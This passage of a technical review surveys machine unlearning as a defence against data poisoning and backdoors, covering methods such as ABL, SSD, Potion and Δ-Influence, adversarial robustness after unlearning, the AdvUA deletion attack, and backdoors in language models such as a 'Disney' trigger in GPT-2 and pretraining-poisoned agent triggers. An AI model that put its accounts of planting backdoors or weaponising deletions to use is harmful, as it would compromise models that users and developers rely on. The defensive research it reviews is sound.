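to the total that training minimises, where L is the loss on that image and γ is 0.5. Above 0.5 this is ordinary training. Below 0.5 the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images therefore hover around 0.5, but the loss on poisoned images falls so quickly that it drops well below the limit. ABL takes the 1% of images with the lowest loss as its forget set. In the second stage it minimises the average loss on the other 99% minus the average loss on the forget set, which combines ordinary training with gradient ascent on the suspects.

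ABL's forget set holds only 1% of the training data, so if the attacker poisoned 10%, at least nine-tenths of the poisoned images stay in the training set with their false labels. Li and colleagues report that 1% was enough even against 50% poisoning. Across ten attacks, ABL gave almost the same clean accuracy as training on clean data, with an attack success rate (ASR) close to random guessing. They attribute this to the attack having a single target class. All the poisoned images link a trigger to that class, so raising the loss on a few of them weakens the link for the rest.

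That reasoning does not obviously cover an attack with many target classes, like the one that defeated Neural Cleanse. Two of the nine attacks also slowed the early drop in loss somewhat. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who makes the poison harder to learn will weaken the attack or need more poison. This is plausible, but an attacker might accept either drawback to get past ABL.

### When the developer finds only some of the poison

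More often, a developer discovers the problem after training has finished. Goel and colleagues describe how much of it they have found with the identified fraction:

α = (manipulated samples found) / (all manipulated samples).

They assume that the found samples are a random selection of the manipulated ones. The developer does not know how many samples the attacker manipulated, and so does not know α.

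In their CIFAR-10 test, which put the BadNets patch on 500 of the 50,000 training images, retraining failed to remove the backdoor even at an α of 80%, when the developer had found and deleted 400 of the poisoned images. The network still learned the backdoor from the remaining 100, or 0.2% of the data. The number of poisoned images left behind probably matters more than the percentage found. If the attacker had planted 5,000, a developer who found 80% of them would leave 1,000 in place.

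Fine-tuning and SCRUB both failed because they train on the retain set, which was contaminated. SCRUB also pushes the model away from its old outputs on the forget set, as ABL does, but Goel and colleagues ran that step only in the first 200 of 1,000 updates and trained on the retain set alone for the rest. This may be part of why SCRUB failed and ABL succeeded, although ABL also had a larger forget set. SCRUB did much better on PCam, a set of medical images with only two classes, where moving away from the false label leads to the correct one.

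Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) avoids the problem because it does no training at all. Where I_forget / I_all, the ratio of a weight's importance to the forget set and to the whole training set, exceeds a threshold, SSD sets

new weight = old weight · min(λ · I_all / I_forget, 1),

where λ controls the strength. With λ = 1, a weight that is 800 times as important to the forget set shrinks to 1/800 of its value. The undiscovered poison hardly affects this calculation, because I_all is an average over the whole training set and only 1% of that set is poisoned. SSD therefore restored the correct labels on patched test images with only 50 of the 500 poisoned images identified. It took 1.8 minutes, compared with 50 for retraining.

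SSD lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10, from 90.5%, and by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100. Its success also depended heavily on the choice of threshold and strength. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of these settings in each test and kept the best. They chose it using accuracy on held-out images and the share of known poisoned images whose predicted class changed, both of which a real developer could measure.

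SSD failed on swapped cat and dog labels even when given all 5,000 mislabelled images. Goel and colleagues looked at the importance ratios to find out why. With the white patch, a few weights had ratios of around 800, far above the rest, but with swapped labels no ratio reached 200 and no small group of weights stood out. Retraining, by contrast, improved steadily as the developer found more of the swapped labels. Developers therefore can't tell which method to use unless they know what kind of manipulation they face.

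### Finding more of the poison, or needing less

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reduces the damage SSD does to the model. It attributes much of that damage to weights whose estimated importance to the training data is close to zero. If SSD estimates that importance as 0.00001 when it should be 0.001, the ratio is 100 times too high, and SSD may shrink a weight the network needs. *Potion* therefore estimates importance from how strongly each weight affects the length of the network's output vector. An earlier variant of SSD used the squared length, which produces more extreme values.

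Potion also replaces the tuning procedure. An attacker who stamps random images and labels them all as class zero will sometimes stamp an image that already belongs to class zero. The network should still classify that image as zero, but a tuning rule that rewards every change on the forget set will damage the model until it gets the image wrong. Potion makes the unlearning gradually more aggressive and stops when accuracy on the known poisoned images, measured against the attacker's labels, falls to 20% of its starting value.

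Schoepf and colleagues repeated Goel's patch tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured each method's accuracy on patched images as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison.

| Method | Patched images corrected | Loss of accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.2% | 0 |
| Retraining without the found images | 40.7% | none |
| SSD | 83.4% | 5.7 points |
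| Potion | 93.7% | 1.4 points |

These figures are averages over cases where the developer had identified 10% to 100% of the poisoned data. When the developer had identified only one poisoned image, Potion still corrected 68% and SSD had no effect.

Potion can fail badly when the attacker poisons more of the data. In *Subtract the Corruption* (2025), it worked well on CIFAR-10 with 2% of the data poisoned. At 10%, it removed the backdoor but accuracy fell to 18.2%, and at 20%, accuracy was 12.3% and the ASR was 83.3%. This may be partly because I_all is no longer an average over almost entirely clean data, but that can't be the full explanation, since Potion kept an accuracy of 73.0% on CIFAR-100 with 20% poisoned. The paper's own method, CUTS, subtracts an estimate of the corruption from the weights and doesn't need the original training data. It kept the ASR near 2% in all six tests, but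 its CIFAR-10 accuracy ranged from 77.7% to 90.8%, compared with about 95% before unlearning. On CIFAR-100, Potion was more accurate than CUTS.

The alternative is to find more of the poison. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from one test image on which the attack has worked and trace the error back to the training images responsible. They use influence functions, which estimate how much a training image z contributes to the model's prediction on a test image t:

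influence = −∇L(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. On their own, these scores pick out poisoned images poorly. Δ-Influence recomputes them after giving the test image a random label and blurring, recolouring or rotating it. These changes break the link between the test image and the poison, so the influence of poisoned training images falls almost every time, whereas the influence of clean images shows no consistent trend. The method flags any training image whose influence falls sharply under nearly all the changes, and the developer retrains without the flagged images.

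This reduced the ASR to below 5% in all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets, while the best competing detectors did so in three. However, most of the flagged images were clean. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found 99.1% of the poisoned images, but only 17.6% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so the developer would also discard about 2,300 clean ones. Retraining and fine-tuning still worked well despite this. SSD and SCRUB removed the attack but greatly reduced accuracy, because they actively unlearned the clean images too.

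The fraction of poisoned images found can also be a poor guide to whether removing them stops the attack. One of the three attacks, Witches' Brew, has no trigger and so is not a backdoor. The attacker adds faint patterns to correctly labelled training images so that the trained network misclassifies one particular test image. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of these poisoned images, yet retraining without them cut the attack's success from 100% to zero. Retraining without the other 80.6% left it at 100%. By contrast, the developer had to find almost every poisoned image when the trigger was a faint wave pattern spread across the whole image.

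Δ-Influence requires the developer to have already seen the attack succeed. When Li and colleagues traced the Witches' Brew attack from a known poisoned training image instead of the misclassified test image, they found only 8.4% of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10, and the attack still worked.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more recent method, RELOAD. It takes one step of gradient ascent, gives new random values to the weights it associates most closely with the forget set, and fine-tunes on the retain set. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, RELOAD restored high accuracy on patched images when the developer had found only ten. The other 90 were still in the fine-tuning data, so they must have been too few to rebuild the backdoor during fine-tuning. An attack with 500 or 1,000 poisoned images would be a harder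 test. On CIFAR-100, an older method called Bad Teacher did better than RELOAD but used much more computation, although it had performed poorly in Goel and colleagues' tests.

### When the developer finds all of it

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether eight unlearning methods could match retraining when the developer knows every poisoned sample. Each method was allowed up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. Every forget set (the samples to be unlearned) was complete and correct, which a developer could not assume if attackers could submit their own deletion requests.

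Four of the methods train only on the retain set: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with random noise added to each update, fine-tuning only the last three layers, and retraining the last three layers from scratch. Gradient ascent uses only the poisoned samples. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the poisoned samples with training on the rest. The other two methods are SCRUB and SSD.

Pawelczyk and colleagues used two models: ResNet-18, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, which they fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews on IMDb were positive or negative. They poisoned about 1.5% to 2.5% of the data in four ways:

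- Targeted poisoning. This was Witches' Brew on ResNet-18. The attack took hold for only about 30% of the test images they chose, so they could test unlearning only on those.
- Indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers accuracy on everything. The attacker picks a bad set of weights and designs poisoned images whose gradients cancel those of the clean images at that point, so that training tends to settle there.
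- A backdoor in GPT-2, with the word "Disney" as the trigger. They corrupted the labels of all 355 training reviews that contained it.
- Gaussian poisoning, which adds random noise to some inputs. It does no noticeable harm, but the developer keeps a copy of the noise and can later check whether the model still carries a trace of it.

No unlearning method matched retraining against all four attacks. The methods did best against indiscriminate poisoning of ResNet-18. The table shows accuracy on clean test images, where retraining reached 89.2%.

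| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last three layers | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last three layers | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ or noisy fine-tuning | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With 750 poisoned images, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 81.67% to 87.71%, against 89.24% for retraining, so it recovered about 80% of the accuracy lost to the attack. With 1,250 images, it recovered 87%. SCRUB recovered half of the loss with 750 images and three-quarters with 1,250, although Pawelczyk and colleagues write that it "completely fails" against this attack. The two methods that changed only the last three layers lowered accuracy further, presumably because the earlier layers were still corrupted. The attack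 is somewhat artificial because Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed changes of any size to the poisoned images, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic.

Fine-tuning generally failed against Witches' Brew. Gradient ascent reduced the attack's success somewhat, but it lowered clean accuracy by well over ten points.

The Gaussian test is the strictest, because it looks for influence that has no visible effect. For each poisoned image, the developer takes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original, clean version and compares it with the noise ξ that they had added:

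score = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε · ‖g‖),

where ⟨g, ξ⟩ is the dot product and ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model never trained on that noise, g has nothing to do with ξ, and the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one ResNet-18 the mean was −0.35 after training on the noise and −0.23 after noisy fine-tuning, so about a third of the shift had gone.

They also used the scores to guess which noise patterns the model had trained on, with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of patterns it had not trained on. Before unlearning, this identified only 2.8% of the real ones, so the trace was already faint. Perfect unlearning would reduce that rate to 1%. Ordinary fine-tuning left it at 2.8%, while noisy fine-tuning, the most effective method here, reduced it to 1.5% with an accuracy of 87.3%. Gradient ascent reduced it to 1.8%, but accuracy fell to 62.1%.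 The trace matters if the goal is to erase the data's influence, but it gives an attacker no control over the model.

### Why the poison is hard to unlearn

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that poisoned samples move the weights further than clean ones do, so a method that uses little computation cannot move them all the way back. They tested this by training logistic regression, a linear classifier, on features from a clean ResNet-18. The classifier has a single best set of weights, so they could measure exactly how far the weights moved when they removed some of the data. Removing 384 poisoned samples moved the weights much further than removing 384 random clean ones, for both targeted and indiscriminate poison.

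The full network's results under indiscriminate poisoning were consistent with this. With 750 poisoned images, fine-tuning reached 83.7% after two passes through the data, 85.9% after four and 87.7% after ten. It was still improving when the allotted training ended, though more slowly.

The second explanation is that poison moves the weights in a direction that clean data cannot correct. Consider a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is the trigger. For a squared error, the gradient is

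2 · (prediction − y) · (x₁, x₂).

Every clean input has x₂ = 0, so its gradient with respect to w₂ is zero. If poisoned samples have raised w₂ from 0 to 3, fine-tuning on clean data will leave it at 3 however long it runs. Only inputs with a non-zero x₂ can change it.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this with linear regression on artificial data. They compared the gradient direction on clean samples with the direction the weights had to move to remove a chosen set of samples. The two directions were almost at right angles when the removed samples were poisoned. They agreed much better when the removed samples were clean and had been chosen to require a move of the same size.

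The linear models are weaker evidence than they appear, because their data were built so that almost all the variation lay in 50 of 1,000 dimensions, leaving many directions that clean data do not touch. The poison was also indiscriminate, and fine-tuning on clean data largely undid that kind of poison in ResNet-18, so the clean gradients in that network must have pointed at least partly in the right direction. If direction were the only obstacle, methods that also use the poisoned samples should have succeeded, but gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the network to guessing. Distance and direction may both contribute, but the linear models do not establish how much either matters in a deep network.

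Differences in budget may explain why *Δ-Influence* and Pawelczyk and colleagues appear to contradict each other. In the *Δ-Influence* experiments, fine-tuning without the flagged images removed attacks, including Witches' Brew, about as well as retraining did. That fine-tuning followed Goel's procedure, with a quarter as many updates as the original training (1,000 versus 4,000) and a learning rate of 0.025. Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed 10% of the original training and used a learning rate of 0.001. Longer fine-tuning at a higher learning rate would move the weights much further, which is necessary under the first explanation. Running both procedures on the same poisoned networks would show whether budget accounts for the different results.

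### From ResNet-18 to GPT-2

Several methods did better on one model than on the other. Noisy fine-tuning was the best method against Gaussian poison on ResNet-18, where it lowered accuracy by less than three points. On GPT-2 with 2.5% of the reviews poisoned, it also removed most of the trace: at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of fresh noise patterns, the share of real poison patterns detected fell from 14.3% to 11%. But the model's accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for retraining. With 1.5% poisoned, accuracy held up but the trace did not shrink. This explains why Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the method as a success on GPT-2 in one place and as a failure in another.

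Gradient ascent reduced both Gaussian and targeted poisoning in ResNet-18, but it lowered the model's accuracy too much to be a practical defence. It did not similarly reduce poisoning in GPT-2. SCRUB showed the opposite pattern, slightly reducing the Gaussian trace in GPT-2, but it also lowered accuracy by several points in the test with more poison.

The results of unlearning also depended on how GPT-2 gave its answer. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that retraining the last three layers reduced Gaussian poisoning when the model had a separate output for "positive" and "negative". For the Disney backdoor, where the model had to generate its answer as text, the same method reduced its accuracy to zero. They suggest that resetting those layers destroyed the model's ability to generate text. None of the methods they tried removed the Disney backdoor.

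These tests do not isolate the difference between images and language. ResNet-18 was trained only on the poisoned dataset, whereas GPT-2 had already been trained on a large body of clean text and was poisoned only during fine-tuning. Pawelczyk and colleagues also did not test an equivalent of the Disney backdoor on ResNet-18, or SSD on GPT-2. Still, the results show that performance on an image classifier is a poor basis for choosing a method for a language model, even one as small as GPT-2 with a task as simple as sorting reviews.

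### Why defences that use only clean images can still succeed

Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared 23 unlearning methods on image classifiers in *MUBox*, using six scenarios, including one where the method receives every poisoned sample. They found that success at removing the poison varied widely with the type of poisoning.

They also ran each method with the settings from its original paper. When SSD was used to forget 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images chosen from all classes, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 50.1%. When it was used to forget an entire class, accuracy was 83.8%, almost the same as with retraining. By comparison, SSD's nine-point loss in Goel's tests, which searched over 50 settings each time, looks better than typical.

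The experiments where a few clean images were enough also used different attacks. I-BAU and SAU target triggers, but none of the poison that Pawelczyk and colleagues put into ResNet-18 had one. SSD could remove Goel's white patch, which was a trigger, but it failed against Gaussian poison across the range of settings that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried. They attributed the difference to their attacks being more adversarial. Noise that differs from image to image gives the network no common shortcut, so SSD may have had no small group of weights to shrink.

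The goals also differ. Zeng and colleagues wanted to stop the trigger from working, and they counted I-BAU as successful even where the attack success rate stayed somewhat above random guessing. Pawelczyk and colleagues wanted a model that no longer reflects the poisoned data, and they judged every method against retraining. Many of I-BAU's results would count as partial failures by that standard, while Gaussian poisoning would not count as an attack by Zeng's, since the model behaves normally.

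I-BAU is also consistent with the idea that clean data cannot correct the weights that the poison moved. In the two-weight model, the perturbation I-BAU adds to clean images amounts to making x₂ nonzero, which produces a gradient on w₂ and allows training to reduce it. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves x₂ at zero, so w₂ gets no gradient.

I-BAU would probably not help against Witches' Brew, because the attacker doesn't change the target image at test time, so there is no trigger for the search to approximate. Retraining without the poisoned images does stop that attack, if the developer has noticed the error and can trace it to those images.

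## Does unlearning make image classifiers resist adversarial examples?

Retraining without the poisoned images stops Witches' Brew because those images caused the error. An ordinary adversarial example isn't caused by poisoned training images, so it isn't obvious what the developer should unlearn.

### Why there may be nothing to unlearn

The argument for doubt has three premises:

1. Unlearning needs a target, either data to forget or a behaviour that examples can demonstrate.
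2. Adversarial examples mostly exploit useful patterns that the network learned from clean data, and otherwise accidents of one training run.
3. Exact unlearning is equivalent to retraining on the remaining photographs, which would teach the network much the same patterns.

If all three are true, the network will stay about as easy to fool whichever training images a developer deletes. Removing a backdoor doesn't help much either, as the two-input classifier showed. Crawford and colleagues' results also support the argument, since ordinary training gave very low robust accuracy even on images stripped of their brittle features.

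The weakest premise is that the developer has nothing specific to unlearn, because a forget set need not contain bad data. A developer could measure which clean samples make the network easier to fool and unlearn those, or could treat the network's response to adversarial inputs as the behaviour to remove.

### Unlearning the samples that do harm

In *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for harmful training samples. Like Δ-Influence, their method uses influence functions, but it estimates how the total loss on a set of adversarial inputs would change if the model had been trained without a given sample. A negative estimate means that removing the sample should lower that loss. To check the estimates, they retrained logistic regression and the last layer of a small neural network without each sample in turn, and the estimates matched the actual changes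 almost perfectly.

A developer can therefore identify a forget set, but it may be hard to use. On Adult, a table of census records, about three-quarters of the samples made the model at least slightly easier to fool, and deleting them all would leave little training data. A sample's effect on adversarial loss was also only weakly correlated with its effect on clean loss (rank correlation −0.16), so deleting the samples that most increase adversarial loss could easily reduce clean accuracy.

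Qiao and colleagues therefore change the weight of every sample instead of deleting some. Let r list the samples' estimated effects on adversarial loss and u their effects on clean loss. When the two goals conflict, the change in weights is

(r − (r·u / u·u) · u) / 2λ,

where λ keeps the changes small. Suppose removing sample A would lower the adversarial loss by 3 and raise the clean loss by 1, while removing sample B would raise both by 1. Then r = (−3, 1) and u = (1, 1). With λ = 2, the formula cuts A's weight by half and raises B's by half. The estimated adversarial loss falls by 2 and the clean loss stays the same. In their tests this reweighting improved robustness more than deletion did, and with some unlearning methods it improved clean accuracy too.

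The attack in the method is very weak, however. It moves an input x straight across the boundary of a linear classifier with weights w and offset b:

x̃ = x − γ · (w·x + b) / (w·w) · w, with γ > 1.

The classifier's score for x̃ is (1 − γ)(w·x + b), which always has the opposite sign to its score for x. An attacker who recomputes the perturbation after unlearning will therefore succeed on every input that a linear classifier gets right, whatever its new weights. Accuracy under that attack could rise only if clean accuracy fell. The gains for the linear models presumably come from testing them on inputs made for the old weights, which no longer cross the new boundary. For deeper networks, Qiao and colleagues updated only the last layer, so any brittle features in the earlier layers remained.

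### Adversarial training under another name

The other option is to target the adversarial inputs directly, which is what adversarial training does. *Self-ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness* (2022) calls it the de facto way to strengthen a network. It looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y).

For each batch of images, the developer finds perturbations that fool the current network, then updates the weights so that the network labels the perturbed images correctly. Each update changes the network, so the developer has to compute new perturbations throughout training.

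The simplest way to find one is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. These tiny changes add up. If a linear score gives each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values a weight of 0.01 in size, moving each value by 8/255 shifts the score by 0.96. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and trims any change that exceeds ε. A network that resists FGSM may still fail against PGD, or against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with the defence in mind.

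A 2023 preprint proposes machine unlearning as a defence against FGSM. Its method, periodically retraining the network on a dataset that includes adversarial examples, is adversarial training. The preprint calls this unlearning on the grounds that the network unlearns incorrect patterns it picked up during the attack. But FGSM changes only the input and leaves the network's weights as they were, so the network doesn't pick up any patterns during the attack.

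Exact unlearning produces the network that would result from retraining without the forget set. If the forget set consists of adversarial examples that the network never trained on, that is the original network, so there is nothing to unlearn. Adversarial training could count as unlearning in the looser sense of removing a behaviour, but so could any training that corrects mistakes. Calling it unlearning adds nothing to the method and could mislead a developer about how much compute it needs, because an unlearning update is supposed to need little. Adversarial training with seven attack steps needs about eight gradient computations for each update instead of one.

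I-BAU and SAU have a better claim to the word, because they use perturbed images to remove something specific that an attacker planted.

Huang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *AUTE*, offer more direct evidence that forgetting can help. They train an ensemble, a group of networks that classify each image together, and make the networks forget data with "over-confident properties" during training. This is meant to free capacity for more robust features. An ensemble of five small networks beat the best earlier method by 2.1% on clean images and 3.2% on adversarial ones. However, the method also aligns the networks with one another and builds on adversarial training, so the 3.2% gain does not isolate the effect of forgetting. The method is also applied during training and does not repair a finished network.

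Other researchers have raised robustness by preventing forgetting. In *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, Wang and Ding (2025) reduce the loss of earlier knowledge during adversarial training by keeping the network's outputs close to those from earlier stages. This raised robust accuracy under several strong attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. The two results are compatible because the networks retain and lose different information.

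Neither result shows that unlearning alone makes a classifier robust. A convincing test would start with an ordinary network, unlearn some data or behaviour without adversarial training, and measure robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the method. None of these papers reports a gain in such a test.

### Adversarial examples as a tool for forgetting

Some unlearning methods use adversarial examples for a different purpose. *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) uses them to make a network forget ordinary training images for privacy reasons. It runs a 50-step PGD attack on each image in the forget set, starting with a small perturbation limit and doubling it until the network's answer changes. It then fine-tunes the network on the perturbed image, labelled with that wrong answer. Adversarial training would pair a similar image with the correct label, so AMUN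 pushes the network in roughly the opposite direction.

The wrong label makes the network less confident about the nearby original image. This is the aim because networks are usually more confident about images they trained on, which lets an outsider guess what was in the training data. After AMUN unlearned a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18, a strong attack of this kind did no better than chance at telling forgotten images from new ones. Clean accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 94.3% after retraining.

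Fine-tuning on only the mislabelled adversarial images reduced clean accuracy surprisingly little, while fine-tuning on the same images with other wrong labels reduced it much more. This fits the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial perturbations carry real information about the classes.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also ran AMUN on networks built to resist adversarial examples by limiting how fast their outputs can change. After AMUN made these networks forget 10% of the data, their accuracy on clean images was 87.6%, compared with 89.0% for retraining. These figures show that AMUN can unlearn from a robust network, but not that the network stays robust. It might well become easier to fool with images close to the forgotten ones, since AMUN deliberately moves the decision boundary towards them.

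### How deletion weakens a robust network

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, directly measured how unlearning affects robustness. They adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with perturbations of up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. They then unlearned a random 2% to 10% of the training images, using a quick gradient-based update instead of retraining. The networks became substantially easier to fool with FGSM, PGD and CW (which uses optimisation to search for a small perturbation that succeeds).

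Zhao and colleagues attribute this to robust training's heavy dependence on data. They prove that, in a simple Gaussian model, a small enough training set gives a higher robust error than a large enough one. Their explanation is plausible, but the theorem does not show what effect removing a few per cent of CIFAR-10 should have. The quick update may also have damaged the network in ways that adversarial retraining on the remaining images would not.

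A malicious user can do far more harm by choosing which images to delete. In the attack that Zhao and colleagues call AdvUA, the user wants the network to misclassify a particular test image that has so far resisted attack. The user knows the network's weights and can ask for the deletion of any training image. AdvUA picks images on two grounds:

- They lie close to the target in the network's internal representation, so that deleting them leaves the target in a sparse region.
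- They lie in the direction in which an adversarial perturbation would push the target. If h is the representation of a training image, h_t that of the target and g the gradient of the loss at h_t, AdvUA looks for a high cosine between h − h_t and g.

The training images near the target in that direction help keep the boundary away from it. After the network unlearns them, a perturbation that was previously too small can move the target across the boundary.

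With 100 deletions per target (0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set), the attack succeeded on about 88% of chosen targets on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and PGD, and on about 90% on SVHN under CW. Deleting the same number of images at random had very little effect, and deleting the nearest images in pixel space did only slightly better. The deletions were tailored to each target, so the 88% does not mean that a single batch of 100 deletions makes most of the test set vulnerable.

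Exact unlearning does not seem to prevent the attack. Zhao and colleagues repeated it with the sharded retraining of Bourtoule and colleagues, and about 66% of CW attacks succeeded after 50 deletions. Some of these attacks might also have succeeded after random deletions, because retraining changes some predictions by itself and every target was an image that had resisted attack before. Their plot for this test has no random-deletion baseline to show how many.

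The attacker may not need to see the weights either. In a test on undefended ImageNet classifiers, Zhao and colleagues chose the deletions and made the adversarial images on a substitute network, then used both against a different network. With 30 deletions, the success rate against DenseNet-121 was 96%, compared with 61% for the adversarial images alone.

### Ordinary networks under attack after unlearning

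Most classifiers have had no adversarial training and have little robustness to lose. Three papers attacked such networks after unlearning.

Tran and Woo (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness in Machine Unlearning*, made two networks forget the "truck" class of CIFAR-10 and attacked them with FGSM. They used a step of 0.001 for a ResNet50 and 0.01 for a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these steps equal about a quarter of a level and two and a half levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. The retrained ResNet50 classified 52% of the attacked images correctly. After five approximate methods, the figure ranged from 12% for SalUn to 45% for Boundary Shrink. SalUn relabels the forget set at random and updates only the most relevant weights, while Boundary Shrink relabels each forgotten image with the class the network would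 assign it after an FGSM attack. The transformer did better, with 63% after retraining and 56% to 62% after the other methods.

On both networks, the method whose results under attack were closest to those of retraining also forgot the least. Boundary Shrink left the ResNet50 with 18% accuracy on test images of trucks, and SCRUB left the transformer with 22%. These methods may have preserved robustness simply by changing the networks less.

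Tran and Woo blame the loss of robustness on a growing gap between classes in how much the network's internal features vary, but the evidence is mixed. Plain fine-tuning on the other nine classes kept the gap close to that of the retrained ResNet50, yet accuracy under attack was only 25%. They also give no robustness figure for the original networks, so the results show that approximate unlearning leaves networks less robust than retraining does, but not how much robustness it removed.

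Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, leave the same gap. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. They unlearned CIFAR-10 images from grokked ResNets and from copies saved before grokking, then attacked both. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the grokked network scored 20.1% and the earlier copy 14.3% at ε = 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. At ε = 0.20, the scores were 18.1% and 11.2%. Liang and Li call the attack PGD, but their formula is single-step FGSM.

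The grokked network scores higher, but these scores probably don't reflect much robustness. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 10% at any attack strength, and the scores after gradient ascent barely fall as the attack gets four times stronger. In the main experiments, gradient ascent on the larger forget set left clean accuracy at 16.0% for the grokked network and 12.4% for the other. A gentler method, which alternates ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the rest, gave 4.2% and 3.7% accuracy under the weakest attack and under 2% for both networks under the strongest.

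*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) provides the most useful comparison because it includes the original network. Its method, DAMP, finds the direction in each layer that is specific to the forgotten class and makes the next layer less sensitive to it. The table shows accuracy on the remaining classes under attack.

| Network | FGSM | PGD |
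|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.9% | 64.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 80.2% | 66.2% |
| Forbidding the class as an answer | 82.0% | 65.2% |
| DAMP | 81.9% | 65.1% |
| SSD | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| SalUn | 80.2% | 63.5% |
| New last layer, then fine-tuning | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| Gradient ascent with training on the rest | 25.1% | 20.0% |

DAMP and SSD appear to make the network slightly more robust. But preventing the network from answering with the forgotten class works at least as well without changing any weights. This helps because an attacker has one fewer wrong class to push each image into, which could account for the whole gain from DAMP and SSD.

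Hatami and colleagues give no perturbation size with these figures. It was probably small, since an ordinary network would very rarely keep 64% accuracy under PGD at 8 brightness steps. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that careful class unlearning does little harm under a mild attack, but it provides almost no evidence about strong attacks.

### When adversarial training strengthens a backdoor

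Adversarial training may not deal with both kinds of attack at once. In their paper on SAU, Wei and colleagues cite a finding that adversarial training from scratch on poisoned data can make a backdoor worse.

This is probably because a trigger is a very robust feature. Adversarial training discourages the network from using any pattern that a small perturbation can reverse, including many of the natural patterns that distinguish classes. If the perturbation can change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 steps, a white patch stays almost white and still predicts the attacker's label perfectly. The poisoned images also keep their false labels throughout training, so the network learns to output the attacker's label even when the trigger is perturbed.

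I-BAU and SAU avoid this problem because they start from a finished network and train on clean, correctly labelled images. The data matter more here than the perturbations. A developer who wants both kinds of protection should therefore check for poisoned data before starting adversarial training. Otherwise, the training could strengthen the backdoor, and unlearning the poisoned data afterwards could remove some of the robustness gained.

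## How do attacks on large language models differ from attacks on image classifiers?

A developer can realistically check CIFAR-10 for poisoned data, because it has only 50,000 training images. Large language models train on trillions of tokens (short pieces of text), and much of that text comes from web pages that strangers can edit. This makes poisoned data much harder to find, and most defences for image classifiers also rely on assumptions that don't hold for text.

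### Which assumptions fail

Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and SAU all look for a trigger among small changes to an image. Pixel values are continuous, so the gradient shows which way to adjust each one. Telek (2024) points out in *Evaluating Backdoor Defense Techniques for Large Language Models* that text is a sequence of discrete symbols. A search therefore cannot move gradually from "stop" to "yield", and trying every combination is impractical because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ triggers of three tokens. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a defender can perturb those instead, but the result may not correspond to any text.

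Limiting the size of the trigger doesn't help much either, because a text trigger can be long and need not be a fixed string. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, list earlier attacks triggered by sentence structure, writing style, punctuation or references to future events. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used file paths containing the name of the AI company Anthropic as triggers. Their backdoor worked even on paths that never appeared in the poisoned data, so someone at the company could activate it by asking for help with their own files.

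Neural Cleanse needs a list of target classes to try, and a language model has none. An attacker might want the model to write gibberish, switch to German, recommend a product or run a command on the user's computer. I-BAU doesn't need a target class, but it needs a correct label for each image, and most questions to a language model have many acceptable answers. A change to the input that raises the loss on one reference answer may only make the model word that answer differently.

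Open-ended output also makes the attack success rate (ASR) harder to measure. A freshly pretrained model will usually continue a harmful request with harmful text, whether or not it has a backdoor, so researchers can measure a backdoor that unlocks such answers only after the model has learned to refuse them.

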